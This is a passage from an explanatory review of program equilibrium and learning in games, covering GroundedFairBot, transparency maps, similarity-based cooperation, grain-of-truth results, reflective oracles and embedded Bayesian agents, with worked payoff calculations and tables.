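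The rule "cooperate if and only if my co-player cooperates with me" is consistent with both mutual cooperation and mutual defection. A faster computer would not settle which one occurs, because no finite unwinding of the rule selects one of them, as Glass (2026) notes in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*.

A program can avoid the loop by simulating its co-player against a simpler program. For example, Duclaux and colleagues' TitForTatBot cooperates if its co-player would cooperate with CooperateBot. However, the co-player may treat TitForTatBot differently from CooperateBot. Another of their programs, OBot, cooperates only with programs that cooperate with both CooperateBot and DefectBot. OBot cooperates with CooperateBot, so TitForTatBot cooperates with OBot. But OBot defects against TitForTatBot, because TitForTatBot does not cooperate with DefectBot.

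### Cooperating without looking

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposed a program that simulates the actual match and still finishes:

```
GroundedFairBot(ε):
    with probability ε:
        cooperate
    otherwise:
        run the co-player's program against GroundedFairBot(ε)
        copy the resulting action
```

When two copies meet, the chain of simulations stops with probability ε at each level. The program at the last level cooperates, and each program above it does what the program it simulated did, so both copies cooperate. The chain also stops if only one of the two programs has an ε above zero.

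Two copies of GroundedFairBot always take the action that GroundedFairBot takes when it doesn't look at its opponent, whereas two copies of DupocBot do the opposite of their fallback action. If GroundedFairBot defected without looking, two copies would always defect.

Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, a strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that cooperates in the first round and then copies the co-player's previous move. When the program cooperates without looking, this corresponds to tit for tat's first round. He shows that any strategy for a repeated two-player game that responds only to the co-player's last move can become a program for the one-shot game in the same way.

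### How small ε must be

Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium if no other program earns more than 3 against GroundedFairBot. With the payoffs used so far (5 for defecting alone, 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating alone), a program that always defects earns 5 when GroundedFairBot cooperates without looking, which happens with probability ε, and 1 otherwise. Its expected payoff is 5ε + (1 − ε) = 1 + 4ε, which is at most 3 if ε is at most 1/2.

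A program that only sometimes defects can do better. Suppose it defects with probability d. GroundedFairBot defects if it runs the simulation and the simulated program defects, so it cooperates with probability c = 1 − (1 − ε)d. The simulated program's random choices are independent of the real one's, so the deviating player expects

3(1 − d)c + 5dc + d(1 − c) = 3c + dc + d.

Substituting for c gives

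3 − (1 − 3ε)d − (1 − ε)d².

If ε is at most 1/3, neither of the last two terms can raise the payoff above 3, so no deviation pays. If ε is above 1/3, a small enough d does pay. The best d and the resulting payoffs are:

| ε | Payoff from always defecting | Best probability of defecting | Payoff at that probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.4 | 0 | 3 |
| 1/3 | 2.33 | 0 | 3 |
| 0.4 | 2.6 | 1/6 | 3.02 |
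| 0.5 | 3 | 1/2 | 3.125 |
| 0.6 | 3.4 | 1 | 3.4 |

The correct bound is therefore 1/3. Checking only the program that always defects gives 1/2 and misses the profitable deviations in between.

The bounds differ because defecting gains 2 against a cooperator but only 1 against a defector. A program that rarely defects almost always faces a cooperator when it does defect. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) sets the payoff for defecting alone at 4 instead of 5, so the gain is 1 in both cases. The deviating player's payoff is then 3 − (2 − 3ε)d, and both checks give the same bound, 2/3.

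Within the bound, a smaller ε makes the program safer but slower. Against DefectBot, GroundedFairBot earns 1 − ε, whereas defecting would earn it 1. But two copies need (1 − ε)/ε levels of simulation on average, which is 2 for an ε of 1/3 and 99 for an ε of 0.01. In a podcast interview, *49 - Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026), Oesterheld agrees that much of this repeated simulation is wasteful, and suggests that a program could shorten it by first analysing its co-player's code.

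GroundedFairBot also cooperates with DupocBot. GroundedFairBot either cooperates without simulating DupocBot or copies what DupocBot does, so a proof that GroundedFairBot cooperates would make both programs cooperate. Löb's theorem again guarantees that such a proof exists. PrudentBot is a harder case because it cooperates only with programs that defect against DefectBot, and GroundedFairBot cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε. Oesterheld shows that GroundedFairBot and PrudentBot cooperate if PrudentBot instead requires only that the probability of defection against DefectBot meet a sufficiently high threshold, as long as that threshold is no higher than 1 − ε.

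### Three or more programs

The obvious extension to three players fails because the programs may never finish. Each program cooperates without looking with probability ε and otherwise simulates both of the others, so each simulation starts 2(1 − ε) new ones on average. When ε is below 1/2, this average is above 1 and the simulations multiply. Cooper and colleagues show that the probability of ever finishing is then at most ε/(1 − ε), which is 1/9 when ε is 0.1.

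In some games, a program only needs to simulate one randomly chosen co-player. But if it has to punish whoever defected first, one simulation isn't enough, because the co-player that defects in the simulation may have been punishing the third player.

Cooper and colleagues solve this by controlling how deep the simulations go. Each program receives a sequence of random numbers and counts how many come before the first one below ε. This count is its position in an imaginary repeated game. At position 0, the program makes an opening move. At a higher position, it simulates every program, including itself, at each earlier position, and then responds to all the moves they made. To simulate a program at an earlier position, it passes on its own sequence with some of the first numbers removed. A simulated program can't detect the simulation, because its sequence looks like any other. The program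 also has to store the results of simulations, because otherwise it would repeat so many of them that its average running time would be infinite for a small ε.

If all the programs read the same random sequence, they can achieve nearly every outcome that programs like CliqueBot, which check for exact copies of themselves, can. For a small enough ε, any combination of average payoffs that the players could reach together is an equilibrium outcome, as long as each player gets more than the lowest payoff the others could force on it.

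This is no longer true without a shared sequence, as the following example shows. Three pirates split 30 gold pieces, and each can cooperate, defect or hire a lawyer. If all cooperate, each gets 10. If anyone defects, the first two defectors in numerical order get 14 each, or the only defector gets 14, and everyone else gets nothing. But if two or more pirates hire a lawyer, all three get 9.

Suppose pirate 1's program defects with probability 3/4, based on a random number that stays the same throughout any one pirate's simulations. Each of the other two pirates then sees it defect in all simulations or in none, so each notices with probability at most 3/4. Both have to hire a lawyer to stop pirate 1, but they notice independently. Whatever they do in response, pirate 1 earns more than 10.6 on average, so cooperating is not an equilibrium. Cooper and colleagues prove that, without shared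 randomness, no programs that use each other's code only by running it can sustain full cooperation here, provided they don't punish a co-player by looping forever. Exactly which outcomes such programs can sustain in general is an open question.

Running several simulations can help catch a co-player that deviates only occasionally. In another of their examples, player 1 can keep 3 dollars or send them to player 2, who then receives 6. Player 2 can return 4 or keep everything. If player 1's program simulates player 2's once and sends the money if the simulation returns 4, player 2 does best to keep everything a quarter of the time, which earns an average of 2.25 dollars instead of the 2 from always returning 4. If the program runs two independent simulations and requires both to return 4, player 2 can't do better than always returning 4.

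### Programs that receive only a belief

So far each program has had its co-player's full code. But an agent dealing with another company's model may know only which company built it, or how it answered some questions. Duclaux and colleagues model this by giving each program a probability distribution over the programs its co-player may have submitted. A rule called a transparency map determines which distribution the program receives, based on what the co-player actually submitted. With full transparency, the distribution puts all its probability on the actual program, and with no transparency, the distribution is the same whatever the co-player submits.

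They adapt DupocBot to this setting as follows:

```
TauDupocBot(k, α):
    share = 0
    for each program with a positive probability:
        search all proofs of length at most k
        if one proves "this program cooperates if it is
        certain that it faces TauDupocBot(k, α)":
            add the program's probability to share
    if share is at least α:
        cooperate
    otherwise:
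        defect
```

The number α is the caution threshold. Suppose a program's belief assigns probability 0.8 to programs it can prove cooperative and 0.2 to DefectBot. The program cooperates if α is 0.7 and defects if α is 0.9. If the other 0.2 were instead on programs that would cooperate but whose code is too complicated for a short proof, it would make the same choices, because it counts only programs it can prove cooperative.

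Unlike DupocBot, this program can be exploited. If α is 0.7 and the co-player is DefectBot, the program earns 0 and DefectBot earns 5. A sound proof system guarantees that the counted programs would cooperate as described, but not that the co-player is one of them.

Some risk remains even when α is 1. The proofs cover what each program does when it is certain that it faces TauDupocBot, but the co-player also acts on a belief and may be uncertain. A program that the proof search counted as cooperative can therefore still defect in the match. Under full transparency, both beliefs are certain and correct, and TauDupocBot is as safe as DupocBot.

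### When transparency adds nothing

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting earns more than cooperating if the co-player's action stays the same. A player therefore has a reason to submit a cooperative program only if submitting a different program would change what the co-player's program receives.

Duclaux and colleagues make this precise. A player has undetectable deviations if, for every program it might submit, every belief that program might receive and every action, there is a replacement program that

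- gives the co-player the same belief as the original program, and
- takes the chosen action when it receives the belief in question.

They prove that if both players have undetectable deviations, the equilibria in which each player submits a single program have exactly the same outcomes as the original game's Nash equilibria in which nobody randomises. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only such outcome is mutual defection.

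To prove this, suppose that in some equilibrium Ann's action is not a best response to Bob's. Ann can switch to a program that plays the best response and looks the same to Bob. Bob's program receives the same belief as before, so it acts as before, and Ann earns more. This contradicts the assumption that the original programs were in equilibrium. Conversely, two programs that always play the actions of a Nash equilibrium are in equilibrium under any transparency map.

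Cooperation breaks down in the Prisoner's Dilemma even if only Ann has undetectable deviations. By the same argument, she must defect in equilibrium. Bob would earn 0 by cooperating with her and can earn at least 1 by submitting DefectBot, so he defects too.

Bob can know a great deal about Ann's program, such as its author, language and length, but he can't use this to influence its behaviour if all of it is compatible with either action. Testing can fail in the same way. If Bob sees how Ann's program behaves on a fixed set of test inputs, she can submit one that behaves well on those but not necessarily on others. Tests can deter her only if her program can't distinguish them from the real match.

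The condition becomes harder to meet as the co-player's observations become more detailed, because each group of programs that look alike must contain at least one program for every action. With eight possible programs and two actions, there can be at most four groups. If Bob can sort Ann's programs into five groups, she no longer has undetectable deviations, although this alone doesn't guarantee that cooperation is possible.

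### How much transparency cooperation needs

Duclaux and colleagues measured the effect of partial transparency in a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 0 and −1, using the eight programs from their earlier simulations. They built two families of transparency maps, one in which programs look similar if they act alike against the other programs and one in which they look similar if their code is similar. The level of transparency is the fraction of uncertainty about the co-player's identity that the map removes. They tried 101 levels from 0 to 1, each with nine caution thresholds that applied to all the programs. For every combination, they computed the equilibria and repeated the population simulations.

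For each α, full cooperation became possible at a critical level of transparency and remained possible at every higher level. With an α of 0.8 and behavioural maps, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 was mutual defection. At 0.48 a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it. Below the critical level, no population reached full cooperation. Most ended in mutual defection, but populations with behavioural maps cycled without settling in three narrow ranges of low transparency.

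More cautious programs needed more transparency:

| Caution threshold α | Critical level, maps based on behaviour | Critical level, maps based on code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The critical level rose with each step in α between these two values. Caution therefore prevents some cooperation even when everyone is willing to cooperate, because programs that require certainty cooperate only if their beliefs identify exactly which program they face.

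The abrupt jump probably results partly from the design, which has only eight programs, each switching from defecting to cooperating as soon as its share reaches α. A larger and more varied population might change more gradually. The results also assume that the proofs whose length is still unknown do not fit within the limit. If they do fit, high transparency still leads to full cooperation, but there is no longer a single critical level. It is unresolved whether more transparency helps cooperation in general, because a program that receives better information may also change its behaviour.

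### Programs that see only a similarity score

*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) reduces what each agent knows about the other to a single number that measures how different their policies are. A trusted mediator might supply this number, or the agents might be able to see that they share a code base.

In the simplest example, each player submits a threshold for its agent. Each agent observes the distance between the two thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each agent, and cooperates if the result is no higher than its own threshold. If the thresholds are 1/2 and 3/4, each agent observes 1/4 plus noise, so the first cooperates with probability 1/4 and the second with probability 1/2.

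If both players choose a threshold of 1, both agents always cooperate. Suppose player 1 lowers its threshold by a small amount s. Its agent then defects with probability 2s, because its threshold is lower and the observed difference is larger. The co-player's agent defects with probability s, because only the difference has changed. Oesterheld and colleagues use the payoffs 4, 3, 1 and 0, so player 1 gains 1 × 2s from its own defections and loses 3s from the co-player's. Its payoff falls by s, and mutual cooperation is an equilibrium.

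That would not hold if the payoff for defecting alone were 5. Defecting against a cooperator would then gain 2, so for a small s player 1 would gain about 4s and lose about 3s. As with GroundedFairBot, a deviation that the co-player only partly detects raises the deviator's payoff if the payoff for defecting alone is high enough.

A different way of measuring how much the policies differ could fix this. Reducing the noise would not, as long as some remained, because it would raise the gain and the loss in the same proportion. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, with a suitable measure, any outcome that gives each player at least the payoff the other could hold it to can be an equilibrium. The score can even be a single bit, but then it may have to be tailored to one particular pair of policies. More natural measures, under which nothing looks more similar to a policy than its copy, restrict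 the possible equilibria more. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and similar symmetric games, the best equilibrium under these measures gives both players the same payoff, because a player who earned less could submit a copy of the other's policy.

Neural networks can use a similarity score because it doesn't require them to prove or simulate anything. Oesterheld and colleagues trained pairs of networks on a more complex Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each action is a whole function and agents can cooperate to varying degrees. Mutual cooperation earned each network −1, and mutual defection earned each −5. The two networks took turns learning to respond to each other. In 26 runs from random starting points, they generally ended in mutual defection, with an average payoff of −5.26. Cooperating doesn't raise a network's payoff unless its co-player already cooperates more with similar policies than with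 different ones, and a random network is unlikely to do that.

In another 28 runs, Oesterheld and colleagues first trained each network to do well against both copies of itself and randomly generated networks. This taught it to cooperate when the score was low and to defect as the score rose. When the networks then trained against each other, they cooperated almost fully at first but quickly unlearned some of that cooperation. Of the 28 pairs, 26 reached a partly cooperative equilibrium, and the average payoff over all 28 was −2.77. The researchers suspect that the first phase may leave networks too willing to cooperate with dissimilar policies, since randomly generated networks are a poor substitute for a co-player that has learned to defect.

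## Bayesian learners that predict each other and themselves

Many agents can see neither a co-player's code nor a similarity score, but if they meet repeatedly, each can predict the other's next move from its earlier ones. A Bayesian learner starts with a prior over the policies the co-player might have and shifts probability towards those that best predicted what it saw. Prediction is difficult because the co-player is learning too, so its policy depends on its own predictions about the learner.

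### Learning from a grain of truth

In *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, Kalai and Lehrer (1993) studied players who repeat the same game forever. Each player knows its own payoffs, sees every past move and plays a best response to its private beliefs about the others' policies. It doesn't need to know the others' payoffs or whether they are rational.

A player's prior contains a grain of truth if it gives positive probability, however small, to the policy the co-player actually follows. Kalai and Lehrer showed that if both players' priors contain a grain of truth, the players eventually predict the course of play accurately and come close to a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

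Suppose Ann gives a prior probability of 0.01 to Bob's actual policy, which never randomises. The probability she gives to his whole sequence of moves then never falls below 0.01. This probability is the product of the probabilities she gave to his move in each round. If she had given his move a probability of 1/2 or less in seven rounds, the product would be at most 1/128, which is below 0.01, so this can happen in at most six rounds, however long the game lasts. If Bob's policy does randomise, she learns the probabilities of his moves instead of the moves themselves.

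The result covers only what happens along the path of play. Nachbar's survey *Belief Learning* points out that players can be badly wrong forever about how others would respond to moves they never make. Ann might cooperate in every round because she expects Bob to punish any defection, and never find out that he wouldn't. Kalai and Lehrer proved that one can always change these untested parts of the policies to bring them close to equilibrium without changing the moves. An observer therefore sees play very close to equilibrium. This need not be the equilibrium of a single round, since patient players in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma can cooperate in equilibrium.

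### Best responses that the prior leaves out

A grain of truth is hard to obtain when both players are learning. Suppose Ann and Bob repeatedly play matching pennies, with Ann winning if the coins match. Each cares only about the current round and thinks the other is tossing a coin of unknown bias, with every bias equally likely at the start. After seeing h heads in n rounds, a player with this prior expects heads with probability (h + 1)/(n + 2). If ties go to heads, the first ten rounds are:

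| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's probability that Bob shows heads | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 2/5 | 1/3 | 2/7 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 2/5 | 5/11 |
| Ann shows | H | H | H | T | T | T | T | T | T | T |
| Bob's probability that Ann shows heads | 1/2 | 2/3 | 3/4 | 4/5 | 2/3 | 4/7 | 1/2 | 4/9 | 2/5 | 4/11 |
| Bob shows | H | T | T | T | T | T | H | H | H | H |

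In round 10 Ann gives heads a probability of 5/11, but Bob's policy is to show heads for certain. Each player expects the other to toss a coin, and the best response to a coin toss is to pick one face, so neither player's policy is among those the other considered possible. Under this kind of learning rule, each player still shows heads about half the time in the long run, so someone who only counted heads would think the players had reached equilibrium.

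Adding the missing policies to the priors doesn't solve the problem. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, describe the resulting loop. If Ann adds Bob's policy to her prior, her predictions change, and so may her best response. Bob then has to add her new policy, which may change his own. The loop also occurs if each player expects the other to remember only the last k rounds, because the best response then requires remembering more than k rounds. To avoid it, the players need a set of policies that contains the best responses to beliefs about that set.

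### Two impossibility results

Nachbar (2005), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, proved that a large class of two-player repeated games leaves no room for such a set if it must also be diverse. He considers a set of policies for each player and asks for three things:

- **Learnability:** if the players follow any policies from these sets, they learn to predict the course of play.
- **Diversity:** if a set contains a policy, it also contains certain variations on it. The set of all policies that a computer can carry out meets this condition, as does the set of all policies with a k-round memory.
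- **Consistency:** each player's set contains a best response to that player's beliefs.

In these games, no beliefs satisfy all three conditions. Coin tosses, for example, are learnable and diverse, but they violate consistency in matching pennies. The theorem generalises one Nachbar published in 1997, and it also holds for players whose responses are close enough to best.

The theorem allows rational learners to reach equilibrium, and some do so without satisfying consistency. But a prior that is both learnable and consistent must leave out some variations on the policies it includes. The survey describes such beliefs as already partly adjusted to equilibrium, so the players start with part of what they were supposed to learn.

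*On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (Foster and Young, 2001) places no restrictions on the players' priors. The players face a finite two-player zero-sum game in which every equilibrium uses all the actions, as in matching pennies. Before play begins, each payoff changes by a small random amount, drawn independently from a continuous range, and each player learns only its own payoffs. The players are perfectly rational, may discount future payoffs at any rate, and base their predictions only on the moves they observe.

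A player learns to predict the other if the average squared error of its predictions goes to zero. If the added amounts are small enough, then for almost all draws it is certain that at least one player never learns to predict the other and that play does not come close to a Nash equilibrium.

The reason is easiest to see for players who care only about the current round. If Ann shows heads for certain and Bob foresees it, he shows tails for certain, and Ann cannot have foreseen that. Both can predict well only if they randomise. A perfectly rational player randomises only if both faces give it exactly the same expected payoff. In an example from Foster and Young, a player predicts heads with probability 0.127, so it is indifferent only if its payoffs satisfy one exact equation. After a given number of rounds, the player has finitely many possible predictions, each giving one such equation,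 and payoffs drawn from a continuous range have probability zero of satisfying any of them. Foster and Young's proof for patient players is harder, because such players may use complicated conditional policies.

The theorem assumes that players optimise exactly and that payoffs come from a continuous range. A player that may randomise whenever two actions are nearly equal in value does not have to satisfy the equation. The survey describes conditions under which play does converge to equilibrium when the actual payoffs have positive probability, as they can if payoffs come in whole cents.

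### Oracles for machines that consult the same oracle

Simulating a co-player may never finish, so an agent could instead consult an oracle, an imaginary device that gives answers no program can compute. A halting oracle, for example, reports whether a program ever stops. An ordinary oracle cannot correctly answer every question about programs that consult it, because such a program could use the oracle to predict its own next action and then do the opposite.

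Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, avoid this contradiction by allowing random answers in one case. A query consists of a machine and a number p, and it asks whether the machine outputs 1 with probability greater than p. The machine may consult the same oracle. For machines that always produce an output, the rules are:

- If the probability is above p, the oracle answers yes.
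- If it is below p, the oracle answers no.
- If it is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random, with any fixed probability of yes.

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano prove that an oracle satisfying these rules exists. If a machine might never produce an output, the oracle answers as though the probability of that happening were split in some way between the outputs 0 and 1.

Suppose a machine asks an oracle whether it will output 1 with probability above 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. If the oracle always answered yes, the machine would always output 0, and if it always answered no, the machine would always output 1, so the oracle would be wrong either way. The oracle's answers are consistent only if the machine outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, which means the oracle answers yes half the time. If the machine asks about 0.7 instead, it must output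 1 with probability 0.7, so the oracle must answer yes with probability 0.3.

Matching pennies works the same way. Ann's program checks whether Bob's shows heads with probability above 1/2, and shows heads if so. Bob's program runs the same check on Ann's, and shows tails if so. If Bob's program were more likely to show heads, Ann's would always show heads, and Bob's would then always show tails. If Bob's were more likely to show tails, Ann's would always show tails, and Bob's would then always show heads. So Bob's program must show each face with probability 1/2, and by the same reasoning so must Ann's. Each program then predicts the other correctly and plays a best response.

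The oracle's answers also depend on the payoffs. Suppose Ann gains 2 instead of 1 when both coins show heads, and loses 1 when they differ. She is indifferent if Bob shows heads with probability 0.4, so her program queries the oracle with 0.4 as the threshold. The only consistent result is an equilibrium in which Bob's program shows heads 40 percent of the time and Ann's 50 percent. The oracle can make both players exactly indifferent because its answers depend on both programs, including the payoffs written into them. Foster and Young's players can't achieve this because they see only each other's moves.

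### A prior that contains its own best responses

These two programs had each other's code, but a learner that doesn't know its co-player's program can use the oracle to hold beliefs about every program the co-player might be. Researchers have developed this idea for AIXI, a theoretical agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI's prior covers all computable environments and gives simpler ones more weight. The agent plans its best response to that prior. AIXI itself is not computable, so its prior excludes any environment that contains another AIXI.

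*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) replaces the computable environments with those that a machine with a reflective oracle can produce. Such a machine can also compute a best response to beliefs about this larger class, so the best response belongs to the class. In *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Leike concludes that an agent with a prior over the whole class has a grain of truth even if its environment contains other equally powerful Bayesian agents.

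This class is learnable and contains best responses, so it must fail Nachbar's diversity condition in the games his theorem covers. A likely reason is that the oracle's random answers exclude some deterministic variations. In matching pennies, no program in the class can always show the face that its co-player considers less likely, because the co-player could then learn to expect that face. Foster and Young's theorem does not apply either. It covers almost all payoffs drawn from a continuous range, but programs can compute only countably many payoffs, which together have probability zero in such a draw.

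No ordinary program can act as a reflective oracle, but Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein showed that some reflective oracles are limit-computable. This means a program can produce guesses that converge to the oracle's probability of answering yes to a given question. The program cannot in general compute how close its current guess is, so an agent that has to act by a deadline has no guarantee that the guess is accurate.

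Wyeth and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, extend the approach to all computable games in which players may move in turn, including games whose rules the players don't know. In unknown games, the players use Thompson sampling. They pick a hypothesis at random, weighted by their current beliefs, and act as if it were true. This leads them to try actions that a player who always chose the best response might never try. The researchers also use their method to build an agent with consistent beliefs about its own policy, a problem that an earlier proposal had left open.

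### Agents that include themselves in the world they predict

That agent still keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the world, whereas the embedded Bayesian agents of Meulemans and colleagues combine the two. These agents hold beliefs about possible universes, each of which specifies both what the agent will do and how everything else, including other agents, will respond. They update these beliefs on their own actions as well as on what they observe.

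A Bayesian learner that predicts its own actions as well as its co-player's can learn about its co-player from what it does itself. Suppose it considers two universes equally likely, one in which both agents are cooperative and one in which neither is. If it observes itself cooperating, it assigns more probability to the first universe, and so expects its co-player to cooperate too, even though neither agent's move causes the other's. It is reasonable to assume that the agents' policies are correlated in this way if they run the same model, or if they have found similar solutions to similar problems.

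To choose an action, the agent considers each option in turn, updates its beliefs as if it had taken that option and picks the one with the highest expected reward. Meulemans and colleagues call this an embedded best response, and they define two kinds of equilibrium:

- In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each agent plays an embedded best response to its own beliefs, and these beliefs give the correct probability to every course of play. They may still be wrong about what would follow from actions the agent never takes.
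- In an embedded equilibrium, the agents know each other's actual policies. They also share a probability distribution over the universes that nature or a designer allows, and use it to work out what would follow from an action that their policies never take. Each plays an embedded best response on that basis.

Every embedded equilibrium is a subjective equilibrium, but the reverse is not true. Every Nash equilibrium is an embedded equilibrium if the agents' choices are independent under the shared distribution. With other distributions, embedded equilibria can include outcomes that no correlated equilibrium in Aumann's model allows, because an agent that considers deviating no longer has to hold the others' actions fixed.

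The main convergence result applies to infinitely repeated games in which the agents know their own payoffs and see every move. It also requires each agent to play an embedded best response. Each agent's prior must give positive probability to every finite history, since the agent could not otherwise work out the consequences of every action. The prior must also contain a grain of truth, here the actual universe, including the agent's own policy. Under these conditions, for any margin of error ε, there is a time after which, with probability above 1 − ε, the agents are in a subjective embedded equilibrium, except that their beliefs may differ from the true probabilities by up to ε. If all the agents also have the same prior, they come close to playing an approximate embedded equilibrium.

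These guarantees are much weaker outside repeated games. If the agents also have to learn their rewards, any combination of deterministic policies is a subjective embedded equilibrium for some beliefs. For example, an agent might believe that any change in its behaviour would be catastrophic, so it never tries one and never discovers that it is wrong.

Meulemans and colleagues obtain the grain of truth in two ways. The first extends reflective oracles to universes. The second uses a new oracle that answers questions about the agents' shared predictions instead of about individual machines. The new oracle leaves out programs that run forever, whereas a reflective oracle assigns them arbitrary outputs. But it requires all the agents to have the same prior, and they can plan only a limited number of steps ahead. Both methods are idealisations that trained networks can at best approximate.

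### The Prisoner's Dilemma between two copies

Meulemans and colleagues analyze a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma between two agents that are identical but don't know it. Defecting alone earns 3, mutual cooperation 2, mutual defection 1 and cooperating alone 0. The agents value only the current round's payoff, so possible retaliation doesn't affect their choices.

Each agent initially assigns probability α to its co-player being a copy of itself, and otherwise assumes that the co-player's policy is drawn independently from the same prior. Let β be the agent's current probability that the co-player is a copy. The agent considers its co-player more likely to cooperate, by β, if it cooperates itself than if it defects. The co-player's cooperation raises the agent's payoff by 2, so this difference adds 2β to the expected payoff from cooperating. Defecting adds 1 to the agent's payoff whatever the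 co-player does, so the agent cooperates if β is above 1/2.

Suppose α is 0.2, so both agents begin by defecting. A copy is certain to match the agent's defections, while an independent policy does so only with some probability m. After a run of mutual defections, β is therefore α/(α + (1 − α)m). To put numbers on this, let the prior over policies give 0.1 to defecting forever, and let the other 0.9 shrink by half with each further defection. After k rounds, m is then 0.1 + 0.9/2^k:

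| Mutual defections so far | m | β | Next action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.20 | defect |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.31 | defect |
| 2 | 0.325 | 0.43 | defect |
| 3 | 0.2125 | 0.54 | cooperate |

From the fourth round on, both agents cooperate, and each further match raises β. If α were 0.05, both agents would defect forever, because m never falls below 0.1 and β would therefore never exceed about 0.34. Mutual defection is also a subjective embedded equilibrium. Which outcome occurs depends on α, which is fixed before the game starts.

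Meulemans and colleagues argue for a large α on grounds of simplicity. A universe with two identical agents has a description roughly half as long as one with two different agents of similar complexity, so a prior that favours simple universes gives it more weight. But this compares individual pairs, and there are many more possible pairs of different agents than of identical ones, so the pairs of different agents may still have more weight in total.

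### Is one's own choice evidence about a copy's?

The agents in this example follow evidential decision theory, which recommends the action an agent would most like to learn it had taken. Causal decision theory instead recommends the action with the best expected effects, and an agent's action has no effect on what a separate copy chooses at the same moment.

Evidential and causal agents can choose different actions even when they have the same beliefs. After three mutual defections in the example, a policy drawn from the agent's updated beliefs would cooperate next with probability 0.26. An evidential agent expects a payoff of 1.32 from cooperating and 1.24 from defecting, so it cooperates. A causal agent defects because it uses the probability of 0.26 for both actions, and so expects 0.53 from cooperating and 1.53 from defecting. It would defect even if it were certain that it faced a copy.

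Defenders of the causal view can appeal to the dominance argument for defecting. Defenders of the evidential view can point out that two evidential agents who recognise each other as copies earn 2 each, while two causal agents earn 1 each. Defenders of the causal view reply that this shows only that an agent benefits if its copy cooperates, which it cannot cause by cooperating itself. According to Meulemans and colleagues, the philosopher Arif Ahmed has defended the evidential view with cases in which causal decision theory leads to inconsistent choices over time. Wolfgang Spohn, whose "dependency equilibria" inspired those of Meulemans and colleagues, instead argues for cooperation by allowing causal links between the agents' decision processes.

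Meulemans and colleagues side with the evidential view because it allows forms of cooperation that the causal view rules out, and because it fits current AI models, which estimate how likely one thing is given another and do not easily represent interventions. These are good reasons to study evidential agents, but a causal theorist could accept both and still think that cooperating with a copy is a mistake.

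An agent may not be able to settle the question from experience. Suppose two copies almost always cooperate. If they err only together, with both defecting 2 percent of the time, an agent that considers defecting should expect its copy to defect too, giving it a payoff of 1 instead of 2. If each errs independently 1 percent of the time, the agent should expect the copy to cooperate with probability 0.99, so defecting has an expected payoff of 2.98, compared with 1.98 for cooperating. As the errors become rarer, both cases approach constant mutual cooperation, so an agent that only ever sees cooperation can't tell which case it is in.

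In another example from Meulemans and colleagues, two agents each leave themselves out of their model of the world but give some probability to an environment that copies whatever they do. If that probability is high enough, the agents also end up cooperating, because each mistakenly believes that its own cooperation causes the other's.

### What replaces common knowledge of rationality

A Bayesian learner of this kind must be rational, but it does not need to know that its co-player is. Instead, it needs a grain of truth, meaning that its prior includes the co-player's actual policy. It can then learn to predict a co-player that always defects, or one that copies the learner's previous move.

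When the co-player is also a rational learner, however, it best-responds to its predictions about the first agent, which depend on the first agent's own predictions. The first agent's prior must include that best response. Common knowledge of rationality involves the same layers of belief. Reflective oracles handle all the layers at once by making the class of policies large enough to contain these best responses, so the agent doesn't need a separate assumption for each layer.

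But the agents must share an oracle, which can determine which equilibrium they reach. Common knowledge of rationality does not determine this. In the coordination game with payoffs of 2 and 1 described earlier, each player should choose the first action if it thinks the other is more than 1/3 likely to do so. Suppose each player's program queries the oracle about whether the other's program is more than 1/3 likely to choose the first action. The rules for oracles allow a different one for each of the game's three equilibria. Programs that use the same oracle end up in the same equilibrium, but those using different oracles might fail to coordinate.

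These agents also have no equivalent of the "undecided" verdict. A single prior gives every action an expected payoff, so an agent always has a best action or an exact tie. It cannot check whether its prior includes the co-player's policy, because it doesn't know that policy. In the matching pennies table, Ann has a precise probability in every round and never gets a signal to abstain, although her prior doesn't include Bob's policy.

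One proposal for such cases is infra-Bayesianism, which the Alignment Forum post *fixed points in mortal population games* describes as a possible solution to the grain of truth problem. An infra-Bayesian agent can use partial models, which describe some features of the world and leave others open. In the standard form of infra-Bayesianism, the agent applies a worst-case rule, like the one in the joining example, to whatever its models leave open.

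## Neural networks that work out a co-player's policy during play

A neural network can learn from practice something similar to the prior that reflective oracles give an ideal Bayesian learner, although nobody can run the oracles themselves. If the network plays against enough different policies, it can learn to tell from a few rounds what kind of co-player it has met. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, found that networks with this kind of practice learn to cooperate in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, but learn to defect if the researchers tell them who they are facing.

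### A pool of unlabelled co-players

Each game lasts 100 rounds. Cooperating lowers a player's payoff by 1 and raises its co-player's by 2, so mutual cooperation earns each player 1, mutual defection 0, defecting alone 2 and cooperating alone −1.

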